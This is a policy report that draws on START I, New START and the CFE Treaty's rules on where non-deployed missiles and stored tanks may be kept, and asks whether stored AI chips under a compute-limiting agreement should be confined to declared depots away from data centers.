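# Should Stored AI Chips Be Confined to Declared Depots? Lessons from START's Rules on Non-Deployed Missiles

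## What counts as a stored item, and why would a treaty say where it is kept?

Treaties on long-range nuclear weapons limit how many weapons each side holds ready for use. The United States signed START I with the Soviet Union in 1991 and New START with Russia in 2010. Both covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. START I expired in December 2009 and New START in February 2026. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but China thinks it is too early to take part, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

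A limit on weapons in service leaves a gap because it doesn't cover missiles outside launchers, such as spares, missiles in repair and missiles awaiting destruction. If crews can load those missiles within a week, the limit gives the other side little assurance about the force it will face a week from now. The negotiators of both treaties therefore wrote rules for stored equipment too, some of which specified where a country could keep it. An agreement to limit computing for artificial intelligence (AI) would have the same gap, because a country could store AI chips in a warehouse and install them once it decided to break the agreement. A rule on where those chips may be kept might slow it down.

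### One missile and one launcher

Under New START, an ICBM counted as deployed while it sat in a deployed launcher, such as a silo (an underground launch shaft), and a silo counted as deployed while it held an ICBM. When a crew removed the missile, even for maintenance, both became non-deployed, and their owner had five days to notify the other side, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary for the Senate.

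START I distinguished deployed from non-deployed missiles differently. The equivalent commentary on its definitions, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, lists ICBMs as non-deployed if they were in storage, in repair, in transit, at test ranges or space launch sites, awaiting elimination, or held as spares. But a missile removed from its silo still counted as inside it as long as it stayed at the base and no other missile replaced it, so temporarily emptying a silo freed no room under the limit.

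Under New START an empty silo dropped out of the deployed count, so the negotiators needed another limit to cover it. Article II, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty* reproduces, capped deployed missiles and bombers at 700, the warheads counted for them at 1,550, and launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed together, at 800. The two presidents had agreed on only two kinds of limit in July 2009. According to the Senate commentary, their negotiators added the limit of 800 afterwards to restrict each side's ability to "break out". None of the three limits covered missiles in storage, but New START had rules on where those missiles could be kept.

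The same missile and silo illustrate four more terms. **Upload** means moving an item from storage into service, which raises deployed capacity, as when the crew lowers the missile back into the silo. (Nuclear specialists mostly use the word for adding warheads to missiles that have room for more.) **Reconstitution** means rebuilding a capacity that its owner had taken out of service. It can involve much more than moving the missile. If engineers had disabled the silo, they would have to restore it first. **Breakout** means exceeding a treaty limit, openly or secretly, fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. **Warning time** is the interval between the first detectable sign of a breakout and its completion. If the upload takes ten days and a satellite first photographs the missile on its transporter on day four, the warning time is six days. A missile stored far from its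 silo takes longer to arrive, and a satellite can photograph it on the way.

A violation must be large as well as fast to count as breakout. The US State Department judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes that the department's annual reports recorded no Russian breakout from the central limits. A few extra warheads would not have changed the balance between the two forces.

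How fast an upload goes depends on the weapon and on where the stored part is kept. *The Aftermath*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) as New START expired, estimates that American crews could arm the bombers within days or weeks, because hundreds of their bombs and cruise missiles are already at the bomber bases. More could come from central depots. Submarines would take many months, since each has to return to port in turn. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race* gives the same order, with 480 more weapons at bomber bases within weeks, almost 1,000 more warheads on submarines within months, and 400 more on land-based missiles within years. FAS considers 400 to 500 a more realistic figure for the submarines, because planners would not want every missile to carry its maximum. The Bulletin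 of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could also add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers.

One FAS estimate is a reason for caution about applying the missile rule to chips. The United States keeps 50 empty silos "warm", meaning fit for use, yet FAS expects that refilling them would take several years. FAS attributes the delay to a shortage of staff and money in a modernization program that is already late, and distance from a storage site is barely a factor.

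### The same pair in computing

An AI chip is a processor, such as a GPU or a TPU, used to run AI models or to train them, which means computing their internal parameters. Chips differ in computing capacity, so a limit on them needs a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Manufacturers mount chips in racks, cabinets with their own power and cooling connections, and recent designs hold 72 chips that work as one machine. Many chips on a fast network form a cluster, which can run a single task on all of them. A ready hall is data center space that has power, cooling and network connections but no chips.

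The ready hall plays the same role for chips as the silo does for missiles. One difference is that a missile in its silo is a complete weapon, while a single chip is almost useless for training a large model. A party that brought chips back from storage would also have to connect them and get them to work together, so the job is closer to reconstitution than to a simple upload.

Scher and colleagues argue for limiting installed computing because they think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. They would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use the amount of computation as a stand-in. Chips are also convenient to control because they are expensive and specialized, and frontier development takes thousands of them.

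Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans any training run above 10^24 operations and monitors every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, but it does not cap installed computing. They estimate that 16 H100s at 8-bit precision and half utilization would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would need about 28 hours. A state with a large cluster could therefore break the training ban in about a day, leaving inspectors little time to act. Scher and colleagues raise this worry too. They write that a breakout might take a decade or more if states decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that supply them, but they leave the chips running to allow safe uses and rely on inspection and enforcement instead. A limit on installed computing would fall between these two options. States would keep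 some chips in service and switch off or remove the rest, and someone would have to decide where the rest should go.

### Spares, waiting chips and withdrawn chips

A stored chip is a finished chip that has been delivered but is not installed. Three different kinds of stock fit that description, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

Operators keep *spares* on hand so that they lose less running time when chips fail. The stock is a small share of the cluster it serves, and most spares go into service only as other chips come out.

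*Waiting chips* have arrived before there is power or space for them. A stock of them can be large, but the owner can't use it until the data hall is finished, so keeping it next door brings no benefit before then.

*Withdrawn chips* were running until a limit obliged their owner to take them out. The hall that housed them remains ready for use unless the agreement also requires the owner to strip it, and the staff who ran them may still be employed there. Owners would have reason to store these chips rather than scrap them, because the chips are valuable and the agreement might one day end. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a stock of 50,000 is worth some $1.6 billion.

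The size of the stock matters because of a simple ratio. If a cluster has *N* chips in service and its owner adds *S* from storage, the speed-up is at most

(*N* + *S*) / *N* = 1 + *S*/*N*.

It is "at most" because a larger cluster loses some time to communication between chips. The table applies the formula to a site built for 100,000 H100-equivalents and a training run that takes 100 days on the chips in service. The shares are illustrative.

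| Stock | In service before | In service after | Largest speed-up | 100-day run takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spares, 2% of the cluster | 100,000 | 102,000 | 1.02 times | 98 days |
| Waiting chips, 30% of the cluster | 100,000 | 130,000 | 1.3 times | 77 days |
| Withdrawn chips, half of the original cluster | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 times | 50 days |

Saving two days in a hundred is not a breakout, but saving fifty might be. The last row also gets worse as the limit gets stricter. If the parties withdraw a share *w* of their chips, putting them back multiplies the number in use by 1/(1 − *w*), which is 2 if they withdrew half and 5 if they withdrew four fifths. Each side therefore has the most to gain from a breakout when a deep cut leaves the withdrawn chips beside their old halls.

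Scher and colleagues cite earlier research that found the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold each year. If that continued, the same warehouse of chips would also be more useful to a party that broke out in the third year of an agreement than in the first. Their draft restricts research on AI algorithms partly for this reason.

However, the ratio measures only what spares add to the cluster they serve, and a party could also take them somewhere else. Two percent of 100,000 is 2,000 chips, or 125 times the 16 that Scher and colleagues would let anyone hold without monitoring. On the assumptions above, those 2,000 chips in a secret cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about six days. Spares hardly matter as a source of upload under a cap on installed computing, but they matter a good deal as something to steal or divert under a ban on large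 training runs. The remedy for diversion is an exact count, and storing the spares far from the data center does little to help.

### The depot rule

This report examines a rule under which a party may keep stored chips only at declared sites a set distance from any data center. The exception is the on-site allowance, a small number of spares that an operator may keep at the data center for repairs. A site is declared if the party has reported it to the other parties and opened it to inspection.

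The depot rule adapts a rule from START I and New START, which limited non-deployed missiles to particular kinds of declared facility. It would do the same for stored chips, with data centers corresponding to missile bases.

Scher and colleagues' draft has several of these elements. Its threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies even to chips that are merely kept in the same place, so a crate of 17 H100s would have to go to a declared facility just as a running cluster would. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners must give 14 days' notice before they transfer any chips, and the treaty's technical body must approve the move. But the draft's article on chip storage and consolidation does not require any distance between stored chips and the halls where they could run. Instead, it gathers chips into few facilities, because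 a small number of sites is easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

An owner could therefore declare withdrawn chips, count them correctly, store them in the room next to their old hall and still comply fully with the article. It is unclear from the article's wording whether moving them back into the hall would be a "transfer" that needs 14 days' notice. If the depot were some distance away, the chips would have to travel by road from one declared site to another, which is plainly a transfer, and inspectors could watch the trucks.

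## Where did START and New START let non-deployed missiles be kept?

The depot rule would keep nearly all stored chips well away from the halls where they could run. Neither START I nor New START was that strict about missiles. START I let each side keep a few spare missiles at every land base, but required separate storage sites to be at least 100 km from the bases they might supply. New START had no distance rule. Both treaties also let the parties keep spare missiles at submarine bases, and Article IV of each, which set the location rules, did not limit how many.

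### SALT II: a promise with few numbers

The rules go back to SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but which never entered into force. SALT II capped launchers, bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles at a combined 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981. It did not cap ICBMs themselves, so a country could build as many spares as it liked. If it kept spares close to its silos, it could reload and fire again.

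Article IV, paragraph 5 of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) addressed this danger. Each side promised not to supply its launch areas with more ICBMs than it needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement. Each also promised not to store ICBMs at launch sites beyond "normal deployment requirements", and not to develop, test or deploy systems for rapid reload. An agreed statement defined normal deployment requirements as one missile at each launcher, so neither side could store spares at launch sites.

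SALT II set no numerical limit on missiles in the wider launch area, so each side could decide for itself how many it needed there for maintenance and training. Neither side could have checked the other's count, because the treaty relied on satellites and other "national technical means", with no on-site inspectors, and satellites can't count missiles inside a building.

### START I: caps and a closed list of places

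The negotiators of START I, formally the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, put numbers on these promises. Many of the numbers concern mobile missiles, which crews launch from trucks or trains. The Soviet Union began to deploy them in the mid-1980s. The United States initially proposed banning them, according to the US Congressional Research Service's report *The New START Treaty* (2022). American forces could not have located mobile launchers in a war, and some Americans argued that the Soviet Union might hide extra missiles and reload the launchers during the fighting.

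The Soviet Union refused a ban, so the two sides agreed on limits. Each could have up to 1,100 warheads on deployed mobile missiles. Each could also keep up to 250 non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers, of which at most 125 could be for rail launchers. A party with more than 250 such non-deployed missiles had to destroy the excess, although an agreed statement exempted retired types with a single warhead. No other limit in START I required a party to destroy missiles. Each party could also have up to 110 non-deployed mobile launchers, of which at most 18 could be rail launchers.

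The Congressional Research Service notes that these caps limited the size of a possible breakout but did not remove the risk. The launcher cap limited how far a party could expand its force before a war. A party that loaded all 110 of its spare launchers would have added at most 110 missiles to its force, and fewer in practice, because the 110 included launchers for testing and training. The other 140 stored missiles would have had no launcher until a loaded one fired, so the missile cap limited how often a party could reload during a war.

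START I put no overall cap on stored missiles for silos or submarines. It controlled them through a closed list of permitted places. A party could keep non-deployed missiles only at:

- maintenance facilities of ICBM bases, and submarine bases;
- the facilities where crews load missiles into launchers or onto submarines;
- production, repair and storage facilities;
- facilities for converting or eliminating missiles;
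- test ranges and space launch facilities.

A missile could also be in transit between these places. A single missile anywhere else was a violation, whatever the totals were. This made violations much easier for inspectors to prove, because one clear sighting of a misplaced missile was enough, whereas showing that a party had exceeded a cap of 250 takes a nearly complete count. The negotiators applied the same rule to the solid rocket motors for the first stages of mobile missiles, which a party could have only at specified production, storage and testing locations.

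The negotiators capped the number of missiles at permitted sites that had their own launchers, except submarine bases, where they set no limit on spares. Each side could keep up to 35 missiles at its test ranges, a limit that fell to 25 after seven years. A space launch facility could hold no more missiles than it had launchers, and it could not overlap an ICBM base.

A closed list of permitted locations also needs a definition of what must be kept there. American crews stored and transported their missiles in separate stages, so START I counted the first stage alone as a missile, and taking a missile apart did not exempt it from the location limits. A depot rule would similarly have to define what counts as a chip, since operators store chips loose, on circuit boards, in servers and in whole racks.

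Soviet land-based missiles mostly traveled in sealed launch canisters. START I treated a canister as containing a missile from the time it left the factory, unless it held a training model. Training models could be kept anywhere, but a satellite could not distinguish a canister with a training model from one with a real missile. A training model's canister could therefore have started a dispute if it was seen where real missiles were not allowed. Similarly, anyone watching a warehouse from above could not tell servers without AI chips from servers with them.

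Two further rules supported the list. Each side could have no more than 50 storage and repair facilities. Inspectors could make only a fixed number of visits a year, and an unlimited number of sites would have made those visits nearly useless. The cap was loose, since neither side had more than ten facilities in September 1990. Each transit could last no more than 30 days. Without that limit, a party could have kept missiles on trucks or trains indefinitely by claiming they were in transit. Article IV did not limit how often the same missile could travel.

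### Spares and loading equipment at the bases

START I allowed spare missiles at bases because a missile might fail in its silo and crews needed a replacement nearby. The number allowed depended on the type of missile. At a base for mobile missiles, each side could keep two non-deployed missiles and two non-deployed launchers of each type specified for the base. It had to store the missiles separately from the launchers, even though both were at the same maintenance facility. Separate storage helped show that the spare launchers were out of service, and it added a step for a crew that wanted to load a spare missile onto a spare launcher.

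At a silo base the limits covered emplacement equipment as well, meaning the machinery that lowers a missile into its silo. For each type of missile, a party chose one of two combinations for each base:

- two non-deployed missiles and six sets of emplacement equipment; or
- four non-deployed missiles and two sets of emplacement equipment.

The choice accommodated existing Soviet practice. American bases already kept only two spares of a type.

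Both combinations restrict reloading, because a crew needs a missile and a machine to load it. If loading takes *t* hours, a base with two spares and six sets can reload two silos in *t* hours but no more, because it has run out of missiles. A base with four spares and two sets can reload two silos in *t* hours and the other two by 2*t*. At a hypothetical base with 100 silos, the spares would equal 2 or 4 percent of the missiles in service. The on-site allowance in a depot rule would work the same way, permitting enough spare chips for repairs but too few to change the balance.

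Under START I, any new storage facility for emplacement equipment had to be at least 100 km from every silo base. For road-mobile missiles, the treaty limited transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a missile to a launcher and load it. Each side could have up to two at each deployment area or test range for each type of single-warhead missile, up to six elsewhere, and no more than 30 in all. The treaty banned transporter-loaders for every other mobile missile.

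SALT II had prohibited only systems for rapid reload. START I also prohibited rapid reload itself, in Article V, paragraph 16. This mattered because a party might have been able to reload quickly with ordinary crews and cranes, without any special system.

Much of this effort went into preventing silos from being reloaded, a danger that does not exist for chips. A silo is empty once its missile has gone, so a second missile doubles what the silo can do, whereas a data hall still has its chips after running them. However, a party could fill data halls that the other side believed to be empty, just as it could fill empty launchers.

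START I's approach to loading equipment does carry over to chips. A stored chip needs network switches, cables, power connections and cooling before it can join a cluster. A depot rule that removes the chips but leaves this equipment in the data hall restricts only one of the two things a party needs. START I restricted both missiles and loading equipment, so a party that wanted to cheat had to hide, build or move both.

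### The 100 km rule

Article IV, paragraph 11 of START required production, repair, storage, loading and elimination facilities for a given type of ICBM to be at least 100 km from any silo base or rail base for that type, any deployment area for its road-mobile version, and any test range where it was flown. They also had to be at least 100 km from facilities that built, repaired or stored mobile launchers for that type, so a country could not store missiles next to their launchers and assemble a new force from them.

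For road-mobile missiles, the 100 km minimum applied to the distance from the deployment area, the zone in which the launchers made their routine movements, so a storage facility could be much farther than 100 km from the base. A deployment area could cover up to 125,000 square kilometers. A circular area of that size would have a radius of about 200 km, so a storage facility would be at least 300 km from a base at the center.

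The 100 km rule applied to declared storage facilities, so it did not prevent a base from keeping spares. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that an ICBM base, a submarine base or a production facility could also store and repair missiles without being declared as a storage or repair facility. The cap of two or four missiles limited storage at the base instead. START I therefore allowed a small stock at the base, with the rest kept at sites at least 100 km away.

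The rule also applied separately to each type of missile. A party could store one type beside a base for another, because a launcher for one type could not launch the other without conversion. New facilities faced a stricter rule. Those for silo missiles of any type had to be at least 100 km from every silo base, with an exception for some existing stores of intermediate-range missiles.

START I's distance rule for bomber weapons shows more clearly what the separation was for. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles generally counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one, and a bomber with conventional weapons did not count toward the warhead limit. Storage areas for the cruise missiles had to be at least 100 km from the bases of bombers in the last two groups, but could be right beside the bombers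 that counted as ten or eight. The treaty therefore required distance only between the missiles and the bombers it counted as not carrying them.

The same reasoning would narrow a depot rule to require moving only chips stored next to a hall that the agreement counts as empty, such as the withdrawn chips described in the previous section. Chips stored next to a hall already counted as full add little risk.

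A distance of 100 km would not have delayed a determined party for long. A heavy transporter averaging 25 km an hour covers it in four hours, and the 30-day limit allowed far more time than that. But a party that wanted to move many missiles to a base had to put them on open roads or railways, where satellites might see them, and had to notify the other side or break another rule. The rule also set a clear legal boundary. Under SALT II, each side could have argued that keeping missiles in a building beside the silos was normal maintenance, whereas a fifth spare at a silo base was clearly a violation.

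### What New START kept and what it dropped

According to its preamble, New START aimed to make verification simpler and less costly than under START I. Russia also wanted fewer restrictions on mobile missiles, because the old restrictions affected only its own force. The United States agreed that mobile missiles could make a nuclear balance more stable, since they are hard to destroy in a first strike.

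Article IV of New START kept the closed list of declared places and the 30-day limit on each transit. It allowed non-deployed missiles at submarine bases, test ranges, and maintenance, loading, repair, storage, production, elimination and space launch facilities. A maintenance facility is by definition part of an ICBM base, so a missile stored there is on the base. The treaty no longer limited how many non-deployed missiles a maintenance facility could hold, but they had to stay in the facility and could not enter the deployment areas.

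The rules for empty launchers were looser still. Article IV allowed a party to keep them at ICBM bases, among other places, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* adds that they could be anywhere within the base. Submarine launchers had no location rules. The Congressional Research Service omits ICBM bases from its list of permitted sites for non-deployed mobile launchers, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that New START kept spare launchers away from the bases.

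| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Stored missiles for mobile launchers | At most 250 | No cap |
| Stored missiles for silos and submarines | No overall cap | No cap |
| Launchers without missiles | At most 110 mobile launchers; silos counted as full | Counted in the limit of 800 launchers and bombers |
| Missiles at land bases | Two per type at a mobile base, two or four at a silo base | Allowed at the maintenance facility, no number set |
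| Missiles at submarine bases | Allowed, no number set | Allowed, no number set |
| Equipment for loading missiles | Capped | No cap |
| Number of storage and repair facilities | At most 50 | No cap |
| Distance between missile stores and bases | At least 100 km for the same type | None |
| Each transit | At most 30 days | At most 30 days |
| Rapid reload | Banned | No ban |

A Russian or American crew could move a missile from a silo to the maintenance building on the same base. The missile would then no longer count toward any limit, though the silo would still count toward the limit of 800. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would likewise let withdrawn chips stay beside the hall they came from.

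New START is therefore a weak precedent for a depot rule based on distance, but a better one for a rule based on declared sites. START I is the precedent for a distance rule, but it combined that rule with caps on loading equipment and on the non-deployed missiles kept at bases.

### Ford's objection and the replies

Less than three weeks after the presidents signed New START, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, sharply criticized its treatment of stored missiles in *Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?* (Ford 2010). He noted that none of the three central limits covered a missile in storage, even one with warheads on it, and concluded that each side could own as many stored missiles as it wished.

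He did not think this mattered much for silos. Their locations are known, both sides watch them, and they would be vulnerable in a war, so secretly filling empty ones would be very difficult. He worried about mobile missiles, which Russia was building and the United States did not have. Under earlier agreements, he wrote, negotiators had accepted that a crew might reload a mobile launcher in less than four hours. A launcher could travel with a reload vehicle and several armed spares, and only the launcher and the missile on it would count.

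Ford was right that New START did not limit the number of non-deployed missiles, as the Congressional Research Service confirms. START I had capped only those for mobile launchers, so the change was narrower than it looked. But those were the missiles that worried him, and New START also dropped the limits on transporter-loaders and the ban on rapid reload.

The US government's case rests on launchers. As the previous section described, the negotiators added the limit of 800 specifically to restrict breakout. The reasoning is that a stored missile is useless without something to launch it. If a party has 700 deployed missiles and bombers, it can have at most 100 launchers and bombers in reserve, and filling all of them would raise its force by a factor of

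1 + 100/700 ≈ 1.14.

The real figure would be lower, since the 100 includes launchers for tests and training. The warhead count could rise faster. If each of 100 added missiles carried four warheads, an illustrative number, the party would gain 400, about 26 percent of the 1,550 it was allowed. That is a meaningful gain, but it is limited no matter how many missiles are in storage.

That argument addresses breakout in peacetime but not reloading in war, when one launcher can fire several missiles in turn. The Congressional Research Service argues that reloading would have been difficult for Russia. It would have had to send spare missiles and loading equipment on patrol with its launchers, then load the missiles in the field under American attack, which it had never practiced. Russia also had few missiles to spare, because it was adding fewer than ten a year, whereas the Soviet Union had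 made dozens a year in the 1980s. A US inspector at the missile plant at Votkinsk recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect. After fifteen years of counting under START I, the United States was also fairly sure how many mobile missiles Russia had. Every missile had a serial number in a shared database, and inspectors could check it against the declared location.

These were good reasons for Russia in 2010, when production was low and the count was trusted. They would apply much less to AI chips at the start of an agreement, because manufacturers make chips in very large numbers and no government has spent fifteen years counting another's stock. The launcher argument applies better. If the parties capped ready halls as well as chips in service, there would be few places to install surplus stored chips, wherever they were kept. The cap would have to be tight, though, because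 a party that halved its installed computing but kept every hall ready could double it again.

Ford's other complaint was that rail launchers might escape the treaty's limits altogether, even with missiles on board. The protocol defines a mobile launcher as an erector-launcher and the "self-propelled device" on which it sits, and a railcar has no engine of its own. If rail launchers were exempt, a country could keep any number of them a few hours from readiness without breaking the treaty.

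The Congressional Research Service, which cites Ford, describes the opposing reading. Another paragraph of the protocol defines an ICBM launcher as any device intended to contain, prepare and launch an ICBM, and a railcar with an erector fits that definition. The protocol did not mention rail launchers because neither side had any. Russia had retired its rail-based SS-24 missiles and closed their last base in 2007. If Russia built new ones, the two sides could amend the definition in the treaty's consultative commission.

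The broad definition makes the opposing reading more natural, but the suggestion that the commission could amend the text implies that the wording left room for doubt. A depot rule that measured distance from "data center buildings" could fail in the same way, because a party could put chips in a shipping container with its own power and cooling. The rule would have to measure distance from any place where a party can run chips.

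The Senate held more than 20 hearings on New START and approved it on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 with its location rules unchanged from the negotiated text.

### After February 2026

No treaty now restricts where the United States or Russia keeps its stored strategic missiles. START I's 100 km rule lapsed in 2009. New START had a ten-year term, and Article XIV allowed an extension of up to five years. The two countries used the full extension in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That ended its closed list of storage places, its 30-day transit limit and its limit of 800 launchers and bombers.

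The upload times in the previous section (weeks for American bombers, months for submarines, years for land-based missiles) show which uploads the location rules could have slowed.

Even START I would have let the United States keep weapons ready at its bomber bases, because its distance rule allowed cruise missiles to stay beside the bombers that carried them. On the submarines, crews would mostly be adding warheads to missiles already in their launch tubes, so rules about where to keep spare missiles would hardly affect the schedule. Neither treaty capped warheads in storage. In its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government told the Senate in 2010 that later negotiations with Russia should address stockpiles of non-deployed nuclear weapons, but no later treaty has done so.

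## What happened to stored equipment under other agreements?

No party is known to have attempted a breakout from START I or New START with stored missiles, so neither treaty shows how a storage rule performs once a party wants its equipment back. Two other agreements are more useful. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) confined some of each alliance's tanks and guns to declared storage sites, but before signing it the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 weapons out of the area the treaty would cover. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran put about 13,000 uranium centrifuges into monitored storage and later took some of them out.

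### Tanks behind a fence

Sixteen NATO states and six Warsaw Pact states signed the CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. It covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. NATO's main aim in the talks was to reduce the Warsaw Pact's ability to attack at short notice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*, part of a US Senate report on the treaty.

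For three kinds of ground weapon, the negotiators limited each alliance's total holdings and set a lower limit on weapons in active units. Weapons above the lower limit had to go into "designated permanent storage sites".

| Per alliance | Total | In active units | Left for storage | Out of storage at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 3,500 | 550 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 2,700 | 1,000 |
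| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) put the share of weapons in storage at roughly 20 percent, but the treaty's ceilings work out to 13 percent for tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery together. Because the total ceilings included stored weapons, they also limited how far an alliance could expand its active forces by drawing on storage. An alliance at its ceilings that returned every stored tank to active units would have gone from 16,500 active tanks to 20,000, an increase of about 21 percent. New START had no such ceiling on stored missiles.

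Article X, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the rest of the treaty, set out what a storage site was. It had a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates for equipment. It could contain warehouses and workshops but no firing ranges or training areas, and only guards, site staff and maintenance crews could be there. The owner had to tell every other party the site's coordinates and how many weapons of each type it held. Article X also governed removals:

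- For maintenance, repair or modification, a party could take out 10 percent of a category at each site or 10 items, whichever was less, without notice.
- For any other purpose it had to give 42 days' notice, stating the numbers, the dates, the destination and the intended use.
- Each alliance could have no more weapons out under such notices than the last column of the table allows.
- The weapons had to return within 42 days, except those sent for industrial rebuilding, which had to return as soon as the work was finished.

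Weapons that left a site on these terms still counted as stored. Weapons stored anywhere else counted as active.

That last provision is the most worth copying for chips. Tanks that a party kept in an ordinary warehouse counted against its allowance for active units, so the negotiators did not need to forbid storage outside the declared sites. A depot rule could likewise count every chip outside a depot as installed, which would give operators a reason to send idle chips to depots.

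The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, a commentary that also covers Article X, notes that a party could put a storage site right next to an active unit. It describes the system as a way to lower the readiness of stored weapons, and so the capacity for a surprise attack, and to protect the large American stocks in Germany. The US Army kept these in complete sets for units that would need them in a war. The Senate committee thought NATO could meet its storage obligation without major changes to those stocks. NATO had designed the rule around its own practice, much as START I's options for silo bases accommodated Soviet practice.

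A fence and a notice period delay a party only while it complies with them. Any physical delay came from keeping the soldiers who would use the equipment outside the fence. The notice period was more useful for detection, because one satellite photograph of tanks leaving a site without notice was evidence of a violation, just as a photograph of a misplaced missile was under START I.

The treaty also limited bridge-laying vehicles, because an army that can cross streams and gullies quickly can attack with less warning. Each alliance could have 740 in active units and had to store the rest. In a flood, a party could take stored vehicles out immediately and notify the others at the same time. START I's limits on loading equipment served a similar purpose. The flood exception would be worth copying for chips, since a cloud operator that loses a data center to fire might need stored chips in much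 less than 42 days.

### The move beyond the Urals

The CFE Treaty's trouble came from weapons that never entered its storage sites. The treaty's limits applied only west of the Urals, and before signature the Soviet Union moved a very large stock of weapons east of them. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) later gave the numbers for January 1989 to November 1990. The last column below comes from the Jamestown Foundation, which reported figures that a Russian general gave shortly before the deadline for destroying some of the weapons.

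| | Moved east | Given to units there | Put in storage | Used for repair and replacement | Promised for destruction by end of 1995 | Destroyed by late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 16,400 | 8,000 | 8,400 | none listed | 6,000 | 1,141 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 15,900 | 11,200 | 4,700 | none listed | 1,500 | 608 |
| Artillery | 25,000 | 1,600 | 16,400 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 2,709 |
| Total | 57,300 | 20,800 | 29,500 | 7,000 | 14,500 | 4,458 |

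The move was legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet, and it was not purely an evasion. The Senate committee gave three reasons for it: cuts the Soviet Union had already announced unilaterally, agreements to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. But the move meant that far fewer weapons would be destroyed. US officials had told the committee to expect the destruction of about 100,000 Soviet weapons. In October 1990 they halved the estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and a year later the committee put the figure at about 23,000.

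American intelligence had trouble tracking the transfers. Much of the equipment came from disbanded units or covered storage, so analysts could not easily tell when an item had left Europe. The treaty's inspections had not yet begun. The committee's report says that data declarations, inspections and human sources would have reduced the uncertainty.

The Soviet Union also reassigned some ground weapons to coastal defense and naval infantry, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. Every other party disagreed, and several suspended ratification over this and the transfers. In June 1991, in its *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet Union accepted extra reductions equal to the disputed holdings, which were 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery.

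The Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. It also promised not to use the weapons it had moved there to build up a strategic reserve, and not to store them in a way that would allow a rapid return. In particular, it would not keep them in sets for military formations, and would store tanks, armored vehicles and artillery separately.

These conditions may matter more for chips than the distance does. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, told the committee that Soviet forces would need months to mobilize and train with the stocks beyond the Urals, even before they prepared an attack. He based this estimate on mobilization and training, not on the length of the railway journey. The committee similarly argued that tanks scattered in small groups matter much less than the same number organized into divisions. A depot of complete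 racks, stored with their switches and cables, resembles a store of division sets. Chips kept on separate boards, with the network equipment elsewhere, would take more work to turn into a cluster.

The United States and its allies had no right to inspect the destruction, only a promise of "sufficient visible evidence". The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* describes little destruction activity in 1992 and 1993 and not much more afterwards. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko announced that Russia could not afford to finish and asked for three more years. He said the stockpile was no threat because weather and lack of maintenance had made it useless. In May 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia would display the weathered vehicles with their hatches and engine covers open, and foreign experts could examine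 them at their own expense.

Russia also missed the deadline for tanks, and NATO temporarily let it count up to 2,300 extra armored vehicles in their place. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia announced in June 2003, twelve years after the promise, that it had finished destroying the tanks.

Kharchenko may have been right about the vehicles he had in mind, but outdoor storage did not make Soviet armor worthless in general. Since 2022 Russia has refurbished large numbers of old tanks and armored vehicles for its war in Ukraine, taking them from depots that include some beyond the Urals. It is hard to know how many of these vehicles were moved east of the Urals in 1989 and 1990.

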